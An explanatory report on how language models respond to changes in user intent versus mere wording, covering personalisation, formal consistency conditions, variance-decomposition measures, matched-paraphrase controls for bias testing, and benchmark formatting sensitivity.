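# Instruction sensitivity in language models: adapting to subtle differences in inputs and user preferences

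## What does it mean for a model to be sensitive to instructions?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write replies to requests. The prompt is the request plus any other text the model receives with it. Instruction sensitivity is the degree to which a model changes its output to match changes in what the user wants, and not for other reasons. A model can fall short by reacting to a stray comma, or by giving everyone much the same answer however carefully they explain what they want.

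Suppose a user asks a model to "Suggest a dinner for four", and it proposes roast pork, potatoes and a green salad, with quantities. If the user instead asks "What's a good dinner to make for four people?", the answer should stay the same, because the user wants the same thing. If the user adds that one of the four eats no pork, the model must replace the roast but has no reason to change the potatoes, the salad or the quantities. If the user begins the original request with "I work at the tax office", nothing should change, because working there doesn't affect what people eat.

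### What the example requires

To be sensitive to instructions, a model has to respond to differences in intent, meaning what the user wants from a request, and ignore differences in wording alone. Researchers probe this with pairs of prompts that differ either by a meaning-preserving edit, such as the paraphrase above, or by a meaning-changing edit, which alters what a correct response must be. A meaning-changing edit can be as small as one short word, as when "eats pork" becomes "eats no pork".

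A model that is sensitive to instructions also changes its response by the right amount. If a user planning a dinner says that one guest is vegetarian, a model that drops the roast but leaves bacon in the salad dressing has changed too little, and one that makes the whole menu vegetarian has probably changed too much. In its document on how Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Giving only one word to someone who asks for "a word that means happy" is too literal, because they may want several options. If someone asks for help with the flow of an essay, rewriting the argument is too liberal, because they probably don't want new content.

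A model should change only what the user asked it to change. If it removes the potatoes along with the pork, the missing potatoes are a side effect, meaning an unrequested change that accompanies a requested one. OpenAI builds this requirement into a setting that lets users make ChatGPT's replies more or less warm. Its help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, describes the lower setting as a more neutral tone at the same length and completeness. Researchers discuss the amount of change and its side effects as parts of steerability, which is how closely a user can bring the output to a goal. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) scores amount and side effects separately.

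Models do mishandle details like the remark about the tax office. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 included the phrase "Given your background as a retired police officer" in its answer to a basic finance question about GDP. That detail came from the user's profile and had no bearing on the question. This is over-personalisation, the use of facts about a user where they are irrelevant or unwelcome, or where they distort the answer.

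A model could meet all these requirements and still serve a particular person badly, because it starts from a dinner that suits most people. Its answer must also fit the preferences of this user, not the average one, which is called personalisation. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* presents this as a goal of the product, saying that one person's ChatGPT may respond very differently from another's, "and that's very much by design". Personalisation is in some tension with the tax-office case. The model has to use information about the user when it is relevant to the request and ignore it otherwise.

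### Why "prompt sensitivity" usually names a fault

Most research papers use the word "sensitivity" for something undesirable. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines prompt sensitivity as how strongly a model's output depends on the exact wording of its prompt, and connects it with users' doubts about reliability. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes dramatic swings in performance after "subtle and semantically irrelevant changes". *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) names its ideal in the title.

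This usage makes sense because these researchers hold the intent fixed and vary the phrasing or layout, so any change in the output is an error. Liu and Chu, for example, take two prompts with the same meaning and compare the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word) under each. A smaller gap means lower sensitivity. They had good reason to worry about the models they examined, all of them small, because the template around a question typically influenced the model's raw scores more than the question did.

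Such a measure cannot reward a model for responding to the user. A model that ignored its prompt and always gave the same answer would have a prompt sensitivity of zero. The fault is better called "wording sensitivity", which leaves "sensitivity" free to describe responding well to what the user asks. The two are easy to confuse. Under the label "prompt hypersensitivity", *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists models whose answers shift with punctuation, spacing or the order of a rating scale. It then adds cases in which a model fails a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs after a "seemingly trivial" alteration, such as swapping an opaque container for a transparent one. But a character who can see into the container has no reason to be wrong about its contents, so the swap changes the correct answer, and a model that answers as if the container were still opaque has reacted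 too little.

It is unsettled whether models that respond well to changes in what a user wants also tend to overreact to changes in phrasing. Much depends on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, which teaches it to follow instructions and to please raters. *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that take images and video as well as text, reports that proprietary models are considerably more sensitive to phrasing than open ones, and attributes this to heavier training on instructions. Qin and colleagues found something close to the reverse in 50 open models, where fine-tuning on examples reduced prompt sensitivity. However, *Promptception* measured performance on multiple-choice questions, while Qin and colleagues tracked how parts of the input combine inside the model, which can change even when the output does not. Neither study shows how the same models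 behave when the user's intent changes, so we can't tell whether the training made them more responsive to intent or only more sensitive to phrasing.

### Two formal conditions

*Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) gives a definition that covers both desirable and undesirable sensitivity in terms of distributions of responses.

At each step, a language model computes how probable each possible next token is, and the software draws one, a process called sampling. The same prompt can therefore produce different outputs on different runs, which is known as sampling variation. Given the prompt "Suggest a dinner for four" a thousand times, a model might suggest roast chicken 300 times, pasta 250 times, a curry 120 times, and some dishes only once. The probabilities of all the answers it could give form its distribution of responses to that prompt. A setting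 called temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model should in principle repeat itself, but *An AI Odyssey, Part 2*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, points out that even then identical inputs do not guarantee identical outputs in practice. Comparing a single answer to each of two prompts therefore reveals little about whether the model is sensitive to the difference between them.

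Write π(· | p) for the distribution of responses to a prompt p, and τ(p) for the intent that p expresses. Kunievsky and Evans require two things of every pair of prompts p and q:

- Consistency: if τ(p) = τ(q), then π(· | p) = π(· | q).
- Sensitivity: if τ(p) ≠ τ(q), then π(· | p) ≠ π(· | q).

A model that is sensitive to instructions gives the same distribution of responses whenever the intent is the same, and a different distribution when the intent differs. "What's the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" should produce the same distribution of answers, and so should the dinner request and its paraphrase. If roast chicken comes up 30% of the time under one wording and 10% under the other, the model violates consistency even if every dinner it suggests is good.

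Hardly any model could meet this definition if it were taken literally. Asked for 1 + 2, a model may favor "three" under one phrasing and "3" under another, and nobody would mind. Kunievsky and Evans therefore add a relaxed version in which an evaluator decides which prompts share an intent and assigns a value to each response. Only the distributions of those values have to match. A later version of the paper, which calls the property "intent comprehension", also tolerates small distances between distributions. The relaxed test measures only what the evaluator chose to value. If the value records whether a menu contains pork, the model that also removed the potatoes still gets full marks.

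An evaluator outside the model also has to say what the user wanted, because otherwise the definition would be circular. Kunievsky and Evans remark that two prompts have the same intent if they reliably produce the same output distribution from the model. By itself, this criterion would let every model pass, because any two prompts with different outputs would count as having different intents.

The conditions also leave out a good deal, some of it deliberately. They concern consistency rather than truth, so a model whose knowledge of the economy stops in 2020 can satisfy them while giving outdated answers about 2023. The sensitivity condition requires only that the distributions differ, so a model that responded to "one of whom eats no pork" by adding more pork would satisfy it. Together, the conditions capture whether a model responds to intent and ignores wording, and Kunievsky and Evans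 build a measure of variance on them. But we need separate tests for whether the response changes by the right amount, avoids side effects and suits the individual user.

### When the wording is part of the message

Both conditions assume that someone can sort prompts by intent. This is often easy, but it can be hard because phrasing also reveals things about the writer that affect what they want. In "dinner 4 ppl, quick", the last word may describe the meal or mean that the writer is in a hurry. A request for "a main and two sides, four covers" probably comes from someone who has worked in a kitchen and doesn't need to be told how to rest meat. "I can't face thinking about this, just give me a dinner for four" calls for one suggestion, while someone who wrote more calmly might welcome several. Kunievsky and Evans call phrasing a "confounded signal" because, in the text that models learn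 from, tone and word choice vary with the writer's personality and mood even when the objective is the same.

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking "What color is a football?" The spelling suggests an American, so the answer is brown, while "colour" suggests a British writer, for whom a football is usually black and white. In the paper's account, a model extracts the literal meaning of the question and may also infer the user's background, and the reply can depend on the meaning alone or on both. A reply that used only the meaning would mention both kinds of ball. An evaluator who thinks the change in spelling preserves the meaning will mark the adapted answers as a failure of consistency, while one who thinks the two writers are asking about different objects will mark the same answers as a success.

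Jin and colleagues do not think one rule settles such cases. They approve of the football inference, though they admit that someone who writes British English may live in an American culture. They condemn a model that writes a worse essay because the request is in African-American English or a second-language speaker's English. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) objects more strongly to the whole practice, on the grounds that it reduces people to "feature vectors" and deepens existing biases.

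Tests differ on whether a model should respond to how a request is worded. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) uses language models to simulate users with assigned preferences. It instructs them to show education, patience and ease with technology through vocabulary and message length, and never to label themselves. A model that disregarded wording would miss much of what these users convey. *Lost in the Request* (2026), by contrast, rewrites requests to email assistants in other styles and dialects and treats any loss of accuracy as a defect. Indirect phrasing lowered scores on all three of its benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules.

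The two approaches can be reconciled. Wording can fairly influence the manner of a reply, and sometimes its content, but it doesn't justify lower quality. An impatient message is some evidence that the writer wants a short answer, but no style of writing is evidence that they want a wrong one. This principle settles many cases, but not the one in *When Stability Fails* (2026), which gave models the same table of gene data and two versions of a request for a ranked list of twenty genes. One version stressed statistical significance, roughly how unlikely a difference is to be chance, and the other stressed effect size, how large the difference is. For some models the two lists were nearly the same, and for others they hardly overlapped, even where each prompt gave stable results on repeated runs. The paper acknowledges that the gap may reflect both sensitivity to language and a slight shift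 in what the prompts asked for. A biologist would expect the lists to differ somewhat, and the experiment cannot show how much difference is too much.

Even the dinner paraphrase changes the request slightly, because "a good dinner to make" rules out a restaurant, which "suggest a dinner" leaves open. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that their own paraphrases also shift in meaning, despite checks by a model and by people. Testers have to judge, to some extent, whether a difference changes the intent or only the wording, and a model's score depends on that judgement. In conversation, a model can also ask what the user meant, which tests often don't allow. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

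### How preferences reach a model

Users can state their preferences in the request, but most don't. According to PYMNTS's *Classrooms Turn AI Into a Lesson in Collaboration*, Anthropic found that only about 30% of users say explicitly how they want the model to behave. The rest leave the model to guess, or they correct its first attempt.

Standing instructions apply without the user repeating them. A developer who builds a product on a model writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message and the user often never sees. Users can also choose settings, such as ChatGPT's control for warmth. These instructions can conflict. For example, a recipe site's developer may use the system prompt to ask for meals that take under thirty minutes, while the user wants a slow roast. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for such conflicts, which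 gives each instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user a level of authority. The model should follow the instruction with the higher level.

A user can also supply examples, such as three successful menus, and let the model work out what they have in common. Memory can inform the model without the user's effort by carrying facts from old conversations into new ones. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) shows one way to fill such a memory. A model reads a past conversation and lists the user's attributes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, with at least 0.9 for something the user stated outright and below 0.3 for speculation. Its instructions restrict the list to stable, general facts about the user. Without that restriction, a system might record "one of whom eats no pork" as the user's own preference, when it may describe a guest who came once, and then leave pork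 out of later menus unnecessarily.

All these methods add text to the prompt. *Tailored to you* (2026), which personalised a model with conversation summaries and questionnaire answers, notes that developers can instead change the model itself. They can train it further on a user's data or use a reward model (a program that scores replies during training) fitted to that user.

However a preference reaches the model, someone has to check whether the output followed it. A simple program can search a menu for pork and bacon. It is harder to define what counts as keeping the rest of the dinner the same, so researchers often give such questions to a model judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. This is convenient, but the judge also works from a prompt, and its scores may shift with the wording.

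## How can a response to meaning be told apart from a response to wording?

When users want something different, they almost always word the request differently too. Adding "one of whom eats no pork" to a request for a dinner menu gives the model information about a guest, but it also makes the prompt six words longer. The model might also have suggested a different menu if the user had sent the original request again. A difference between two menus could therefore come from the meaning, the wording or chance.

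Researchers separate the effects of meaning and wording in two main ways. Kunievsky and Evans vary both intent and phrasing in one large experiment, then work out how much of the variation in the answers comes from each. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, check whether a single kind of edit changes the output more than a paraphrase of about the same size does.

### Dividing up the variation

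Kunievsky and Evans's experiment requires several intents, several phrasings of each intent, repeated answers to each phrasing, and a number taken from each answer. In the first version of their paper, one question is how long it will take to make a given number of deliveries in downtown San Francisco. The intent changes with the number of deliveries, since a driver with ten needs a different estimate from a driver with five. The number taken from each answer is the estimated time.

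Suppose a tester asks about 5 stops and 10 stops, words each question in two ways, and collects many answers to each of the four prompts. The average answers, in hours, are as follows.

| | Phrasing A | Phrasing B | Average for the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stops | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 stops | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Answers to the same prompt also differ, with a variance (the average squared distance from their mean) of 0.04. Variance is useful here because the contributions of intent, wording and sampling add up to the total variance.

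The overall average is 3.2 hours. The average for each of the two intents is 1.0 hour from that, so intent contributes a variance of 1.0² = 1.00. Within each intent, the average for each of the two phrasings is 0.2 hours from the intent's average, so wording contributes 0.2² = 0.04. Sampling variation contributes another 0.04, for a total of 1.08. Intent therefore explains about 0.93 of the variance (1.00/1.08), while wording and sampling explain about 0.04 each.

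For the general case, write v for the number read off a response, I for the intent, and p for the prompt, which expresses one intent in one phrasing. E stands for an average, Var for a variance, and the vertical bar for "given". The latest version of the paper, *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, gives the three shares these names:

- Intent Sensitivity: IS = Var(E[v | I]) / Var(v)
- Articulation Sensitivity: AS = E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] / Var(v)
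- Model Uncertainty: MU = E[Var(v | p)] / Var(v)

The shares always sum to one. Articulation Sensitivity is another name for wording sensitivity. Model Uncertainty is the share due to sampling variation, which grows when a model lacks the relevant knowledge or when the question has many good answers. High Model Uncertainty is a bad sign if the prompt is "What is 1+1?" but acceptable if it asks for a random joke.

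Kunievsky and Evans also report the Meaningful Variability Share, which leaves out sampling and compares only intent and wording: MVS = IS / (IS + AS). In the delivery example, it is 1.00/1.04, or about 0.96.

Collecting repeated answers is expensive, but without them a tester will mistake noise for an effect of the prompt. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for 10–34% of the variance. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, apply a similar decomposition to newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They use test questions of varying difficulty in place of Kunievsky and Evans's intents, and score each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Because they ran each prompt only once, they cannot separate the effect of wording from sampling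 noise, so they treat their figure for wording as an upper bound.

With too few answers per prompt, chance differences between the averages can also look like effects of intent or wording. Kunievsky and Evans correct for this with a statistical model that pulls unreliable averages toward the overall mean. With this correction, the shares were nearly the same with 5 answers per prompt as with 25.

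### Results for five open models

For the latest version, Kunievsky and Evans had a language model generate 24 estimation questions in each of five areas: transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question has a slot that takes 12 values. One question is how much energy an adult uses in an hour of some activity, which can be walking, typing, gardening or one of nine others. Each value counts as a separate intent.

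GPT-4.1 produced the paraphrases by translating each question through two other languages and back into English. At least one of the two had to be Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, which differ enough from English to change the wording substantially. The same model then discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning or the speaker. A program chose the ten paraphrases that differed most from one another out of 500 candidates. Two people checked a sample of 200 paraphrases; one judged that 95% kept the original intent, and the other 91%. With 25 answers per prompt, each question required 12 × 10 × 25 = 3,000 answers from each model.

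The five models were three Llama 3 models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion, all from 2024 and 2025. On average, intent explained about 38% of the variation, wording 16% and sampling 46%. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because another check in the same paper, also averaged over the models, gave 27% for wording.

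Intent explained roughly 20% of the variation in the two small Llama models and roughly 50% in the larger models. When asked how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge per hour, the 3-billion-parameter model gave much the same spread of answers for mornings, evenings and weekends, with an IS of 0.03. When asked how long people wait each day for things like buses, parcels and medical appointments, the 70-billion-parameter model gave clearly different answers for each, with an IS of 0.76.

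Yet the small models tended to have higher MVS. This is possible because most of their variation came from sampling, which MVS excludes. A model with an IS of 0.03 and an AS of 0.01 would have an MVS of 0.75, although its answers hardly depend on the question. Kunievsky and Evans therefore add an Intent Comprehension Index, the harmonic mean of IS and MVS, which is low if either is low. The index would be 0.06 for this hypothetical model, compared with 0.80 for the 70-billion-parameter model's answers about waiting times.

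The first version of the paper used only 15 questions with three intents each, and the 70-billion model had the highest MVS in four of the five areas. The ranking by MVS evidently depends a good deal on the questions. In both versions, though, the larger models responded more to intent and somewhat more to wording. One question in the first version asked how many trucks someone should rent to carry a given number of boxes. Rewording it accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation in the 8-billion model's answers, but changing the number of boxes made little difference either. The 70-billion model recommended more trucks as the boxes increased, but its answers also depended more on the phrasing, so a test of wording alone would have favored the smaller model.

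### What the shares leave out

Like the sensitivity condition, the shares don't depend on the direction in which predictions change. Suppose the delivery model swapped its answers, predicting 4.2 hours for 5 stops and 2.2 hours for 10. Every variance would stay the same, so the model's IS would still be 0.93 and its MVS 0.96, even though it would now predict less time for more stops.

The scores also depend on how far apart the intents are. In the original table, each extra stop adds 0.4 hours. If the tester had compared 5 stops with 6, the averages for the two intents would have been 2.2 and 2.6 hours, and intent would have contributed a variance of only 0.04. Each share would then be one third and the MVS would be 0.5 for the same model. Lowering the temperature also changes the scores, because it reduces Model Uncertainty and raises the other shares. Scores can reasonably be compared between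 models that answered the same prompts at the same settings, as these five did, but an IS of 0.5 means little by itself.

AS compares only the average answers, so it can miss violations of the consistency condition, which concerns whole distributions. If one phrasing always produced an estimate of 3 hours and another produced 1 hour half the time and 5 hours the other half, the averages would match and AS would be zero, even though a user would notice the difference.

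Not all variation between phrasings is necessarily a fault. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which splits variance in a related way, requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. If a paraphrase drops the request for a single figure, for example, the model may reasonably give a range. The slight shifts of meaning in Kunievsky and Evans's paraphrases would inflate AS in the same way.

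Counting each value in the slot as a separate intent avoids circularly defining intent by the model's own output, but different values don't always call for different answers. For example, one question asks for the average body mass index of various groups, including "adults" and "middle-aged adults". The correct figures for these two are probably close, so a well-informed model would give similar answers, which would lower its IS.

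### When the answer is not a number

The tester has to reduce every response to something measurable, which is easy for a delivery time but hard for a dinner menu. For free text, Kunievsky and Evans suggest converting each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and dividing up the variation in those numbers. The result still depends on whether the embedding captures what the user cares about, such as whether the dressing contains bacon.

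When a model's answers are categories, entropy replaces variance. Entropy is zero if the model always picks the same category and highest if it picks all of them equally often. The share for intent is the fraction by which entropy falls once the tester knows the intent. A test of this method on loan decisions used 12 invented applicants and 10 paraphrases of the bank's instructions. The small Llama models often gave different decisions on the same applicant under identical instructions. The Gemma models and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model mostly responded to the applicant's circumstances, but some paraphrases also made that Llama model more or less favorable to the same applicant.

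Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, offer two simpler measures for developers who use a model to sort text into categories. They reword the instructions 30 times and record how often the model chooses each category for a given text. Their "sensitivity" is the entropy of these choices, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1:

S = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) / ln C

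Here p(y) is the proportion of rewordings under which the model chooses category y, and C is the number of categories. This measures what this report calls wording sensitivity. A developer can calculate it without knowing the correct answers, and so can use it to find problem inputs in unlabelled data. When Llama 3 sorted questions by the kind of answer they called for, many of the questions with the highest sensitivity asked for dates. A question about when the Hindenburg crashed scored 0.67, and the model classified it correctly under 17 of the 30 rewordings. After Errica and colleagues added a sentence to specify that dates count as numbers, the score fell to 0.08 and the model classified the question correctly 29 times.

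Their "consistency" compares two texts that belong in the same category. If p and q are the proportions for the two texts, consistency equals 1 − ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|, summed over categories c, and it is 1 when the proportions match. Among cases where sensitivity was at least 0.05, sensitivity and consistency were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so they provide different information. But a model that put every text in the same category would get a perfect 0 for sensitivity and a perfect 1 for consistency. Errica and colleagues intend developers to use both measures alongside accuracy, which would expose such a model.

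### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Testers often want to know whether one particular detail affects a model's answer, such as whether a patient's gender affects a diagnosis when it shouldn't. The usual method, called counterfactual prompting, is to change that detail, leave everything else alone and count how often the answer changes.

Yang and colleagues compared the effects of changing meaning and changing wording on 919 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, after removing those in which gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, while paraphrasing a sentence and keeping the gender the same changed 14.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the 14.9% alone is not strong evidence of gender bias.

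In their view, the usual method misattributes the effect because nobody can change the patient's gender in a prompt without also changing the text. Statisticians call such an edit a compound treatment because it combines the factor of interest with other changes. The paraphrase acts like a placebo in a drug trial. It shows how much the answers shift from rewording alone, and only a shift beyond that counts as evidence that gender affects them.

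This doesn't make the model safe to use, because a changed diagnosis can harm a patient whether a gender swap or a synonym caused it. Bias can also be harder to detect in a very erratic model, since the noise can mask a real effect of gender. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was less erratic and did show a small effect. The gender swap changed 7.4% of its answers and the paraphrase changed 6.0%, a gap that chance would produce only about 4% of the time.

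The same comparison can test edits that should matter. Adding "one of whom eats no pork" to a request for a menu should change the menu much more than a paraphrase of similar size does, while adding an irrelevant detail such as "I work at the tax office" should change it no more than the paraphrase does.

### Why the paraphrase must match the edit in size

Heavier paraphrases change a model's answers more often. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 patient descriptions, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens, and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home. The share of answers that changed rose from 6% with the lightest paraphrases to 14% with the heaviest. If a tester compared a one-word gender swap with a heavy rewrite, the swap would look harmless, whatever its effect.

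They therefore match each control paraphrase to its edit. They measure what fraction of the tokens the edit changed, then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original so that the same fraction changes, to within half a percentage point, with up to 50 attempts. In one description, a woman says her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the 58 tokens, so the matching paraphrase also changes one, calling the ache "fairly" intense instead of "somewhat" intense.

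Matching paraphrases to edits works well when the edits are small but badly when they are large. Of the edits that changed at most 5% of the tokens, 97.5% had a paraphrase within the tolerance, compared with 22% of those that changed more than 20%. All the paraphrases outside the tolerance changed too little, so using them as a control could exaggerate the effect of a large edit but could not hide it.

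The paraphrases may also change the meaning. Yang and colleagues point out that even slight rewording of a medical text can shift the emphasis or make a patient seem less reliable. The control would then include effects of changed meaning, so an edit would need a larger effect to stand out. The researchers therefore interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, which does not show that the edit has no effect.

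### Changes that leave the answer the same

The percentages for MedQA are flip rates, the share of cases in which the final answer changes. A flip rate is easy to understand but doesn't show how much the model's probabilities change. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 after an edit. "Yes" is still the more likely answer, so no flip occurs. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the more likely answer changes, although the probability has fallen by only 0.02.

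Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the probabilities themselves. If P and Q are the distributions before and after the edit and M is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(k) log₂ [P(k) / M(k)]

The sum runs over the possible answers k. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. JSD is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of about 0.021, while the fall from 0.51 to 0.49 gives about 0.0003, roughly 70 times less. JSD therefore ranks the two changes sensibly, unlike the flip rate, which reverses their order.

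In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. The gap was widest when a model nearly always gave the same answer and so rarely flipped. However, JSD requires the model's probabilities, which companies don't provide for some closed models, including Claude. It is also better suited to questions with a fixed set of answers, since you can learn little about a whole essay from the probabilities of the next token.

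### Re-examining a medical study

Yang and colleagues used these tools to revisit a published result. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had edited patient descriptions without changing the clinical facts. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the text in an uncertain style (with words like "maybe") or a colorful one (with words like "wow"). Four models and a group of medical students then answered three questions about each patient: whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether to order tests or other resources. The models' answers changed more than the students', and Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that models are more sensitive to gender and style.

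Yang and colleagues repeated the test with two Llama 3.1 models and added the matched paraphrases. They made 120 comparisons, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models. Only five showed an effect significantly larger than the paraphrase's. All five involved the colorful style and the 8-billion-parameter model, and they covered two of the three questions, so they amount to two findings that each appeared on several measures. Changes of gender never had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases. The re-analysis did not include people, so the models may well be less stable than medical students, but it undermines the claim that the models react to gender in particular.

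With only 100 patients and a strict threshold for significance, the test could have missed small effects, but it does detect large ones. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer in 87% of cases, far more often than after a paraphrase. Making the patient one year older, which should not affect the answer to this question, had almost no effect.

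They also checked whether repeated sampling would have been a sufficient control. They drew ten answers to each prompt and compared the effect of each edit with the model's ordinary variation between runs. The effect exceeded that variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but it could also be distinguished from the effect of the paraphrase in only two of those 14. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain the whole drop from 14 to two. Even so, an effect too large to be sampling noise may still come from wording.

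### Finding the direction of an effect

Flip rate and JSD measure how much the output changes but not in which direction. If swapping a gender made some diagnoses more serious and others less so, both measures would rise even if neither gender fared worse on average. To detect a consistent bias, Yang and colleagues use a regression:

Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + εᵢ

For each text i, Δᵢ is the change in the model's output, dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is the part of the change that the swap doesn't explain. If the swaps push the output in random directions, β will be close to zero. If they push it consistently one way, the sign of β gives the direction and its size gives the average shift.

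They tried this on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, by asking two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For the 32-billion-parameter model, β was about −0.5, which means that a swap to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit and cut the odds by about 39%. Even so, swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. The bias seldom changed an answer because the models were usually very confident, with log-odds that typically lay 15 to 20 units from the average. It would matter much more for a biography where the model's odds were close to even.

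This result also suggests caution about one of their null findings. DiscrimEval is a set of yes-or-no decisions about people whose age, race and gender the tester can change. When Yang and colleagues changed a white person's race to Black, Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" rose by 1.00 on average, twice the shift in the biographies. Yet none of the 14 changes of age, race or gender had an effect that was distinguishable from that of a matched paraphrase. These tests measured only the size of the change, and a consistent shift toward "yes" can be the same size as paraphrase effects that go in both directions and cancel out. Yang and colleagues did not use the regression here because it is less suited to data in which every profile has the same point of comparison. Comparing the average signed shifts after the edit and after the paraphrase would help show whether the model favors one group.

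## Do models hold steady when only the wording changes?

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed that trivial formatting details could drastically change a model's score on a benchmark. They kept each question the same and varied the separators, capital letters and spacing around it. One version might begin with "Question:" and another with "QUESTION-". According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, the gap in accuracy between equivalent formats reached 76 percentage points. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues ran 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model scored highest. Size didn't obviously help, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had a gap of 45 points between its best and worst prompts.

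More recent large models do much better on this kind of test. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared formats on ten classification and multiple-choice tasks. The average gap between the best and worst format was 19 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 16 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. On some tasks, the gap was still 8 to 10 points for the two large models.

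### How strict marking exaggerates the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity came from the way researchers marked the answers. Benchmarks often use simple programs to mark answers. For free-form answers, a program may count the words shared with a reference answer. If the reference is "He was a doctor" and a new template leads the model to write "The man practised medicine", the score falls although the answer is just as good. For multiple-choice questions, a program may ignore what the model writes and check which option letter it gives the highest probability. This works if the model is about to write a letter, but if the template makes it more likely to begin with "The correct option is", the letters' probabilities are a poor guide to its choice.

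Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under strict marking, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the models also became more stable. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from about 0.3 to 0.92, where 1 means two templates put the models in the same order and around 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

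The judge helped less on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. It reached 0.90 when Hua and colleagues added the three closed models, but wide gaps in ability can keep models in the same order even when all their scores change. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the marking program already recognised equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 with or without the judge.

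The two papers disagree about which strict marking method distorts results more. Hua and colleagues found Gemma 2 erratic when they compared the probabilities of the options. Seleznyov and colleagues found the same model steady under that method, but erratic when it wrote out answers that had to match exactly. Their prompts included two solved examples in the same format as the question, which may have made the probabilities more informative. A large swing in a strictly marked score is weak evidence about the model until someone reads the answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that model judges are also sensitive to wording.

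### Changes that remain under fair marking

A good judge accepts correct answers that a program marked wrong, but some templates do lead to different answers. Hua and colleagues asked one model 50 questions from each benchmark, using all 12 templates for each question, and had people mark the answers. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of all the questions and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. The models always chose the most probable token, so sampling can explain little of this variation.

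Average accuracy hides changes in individual answers when they cancel out. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of two phrasings, its score is the same, but as many as 40 questions may have switched between right and wrong. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* found this pattern in small Llama and Qwen models. A single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every question, and 54% of the variation came from particular phrasings suiting particular questions. A stable average is therefore more useful to someone choosing between models than to a user with one question.

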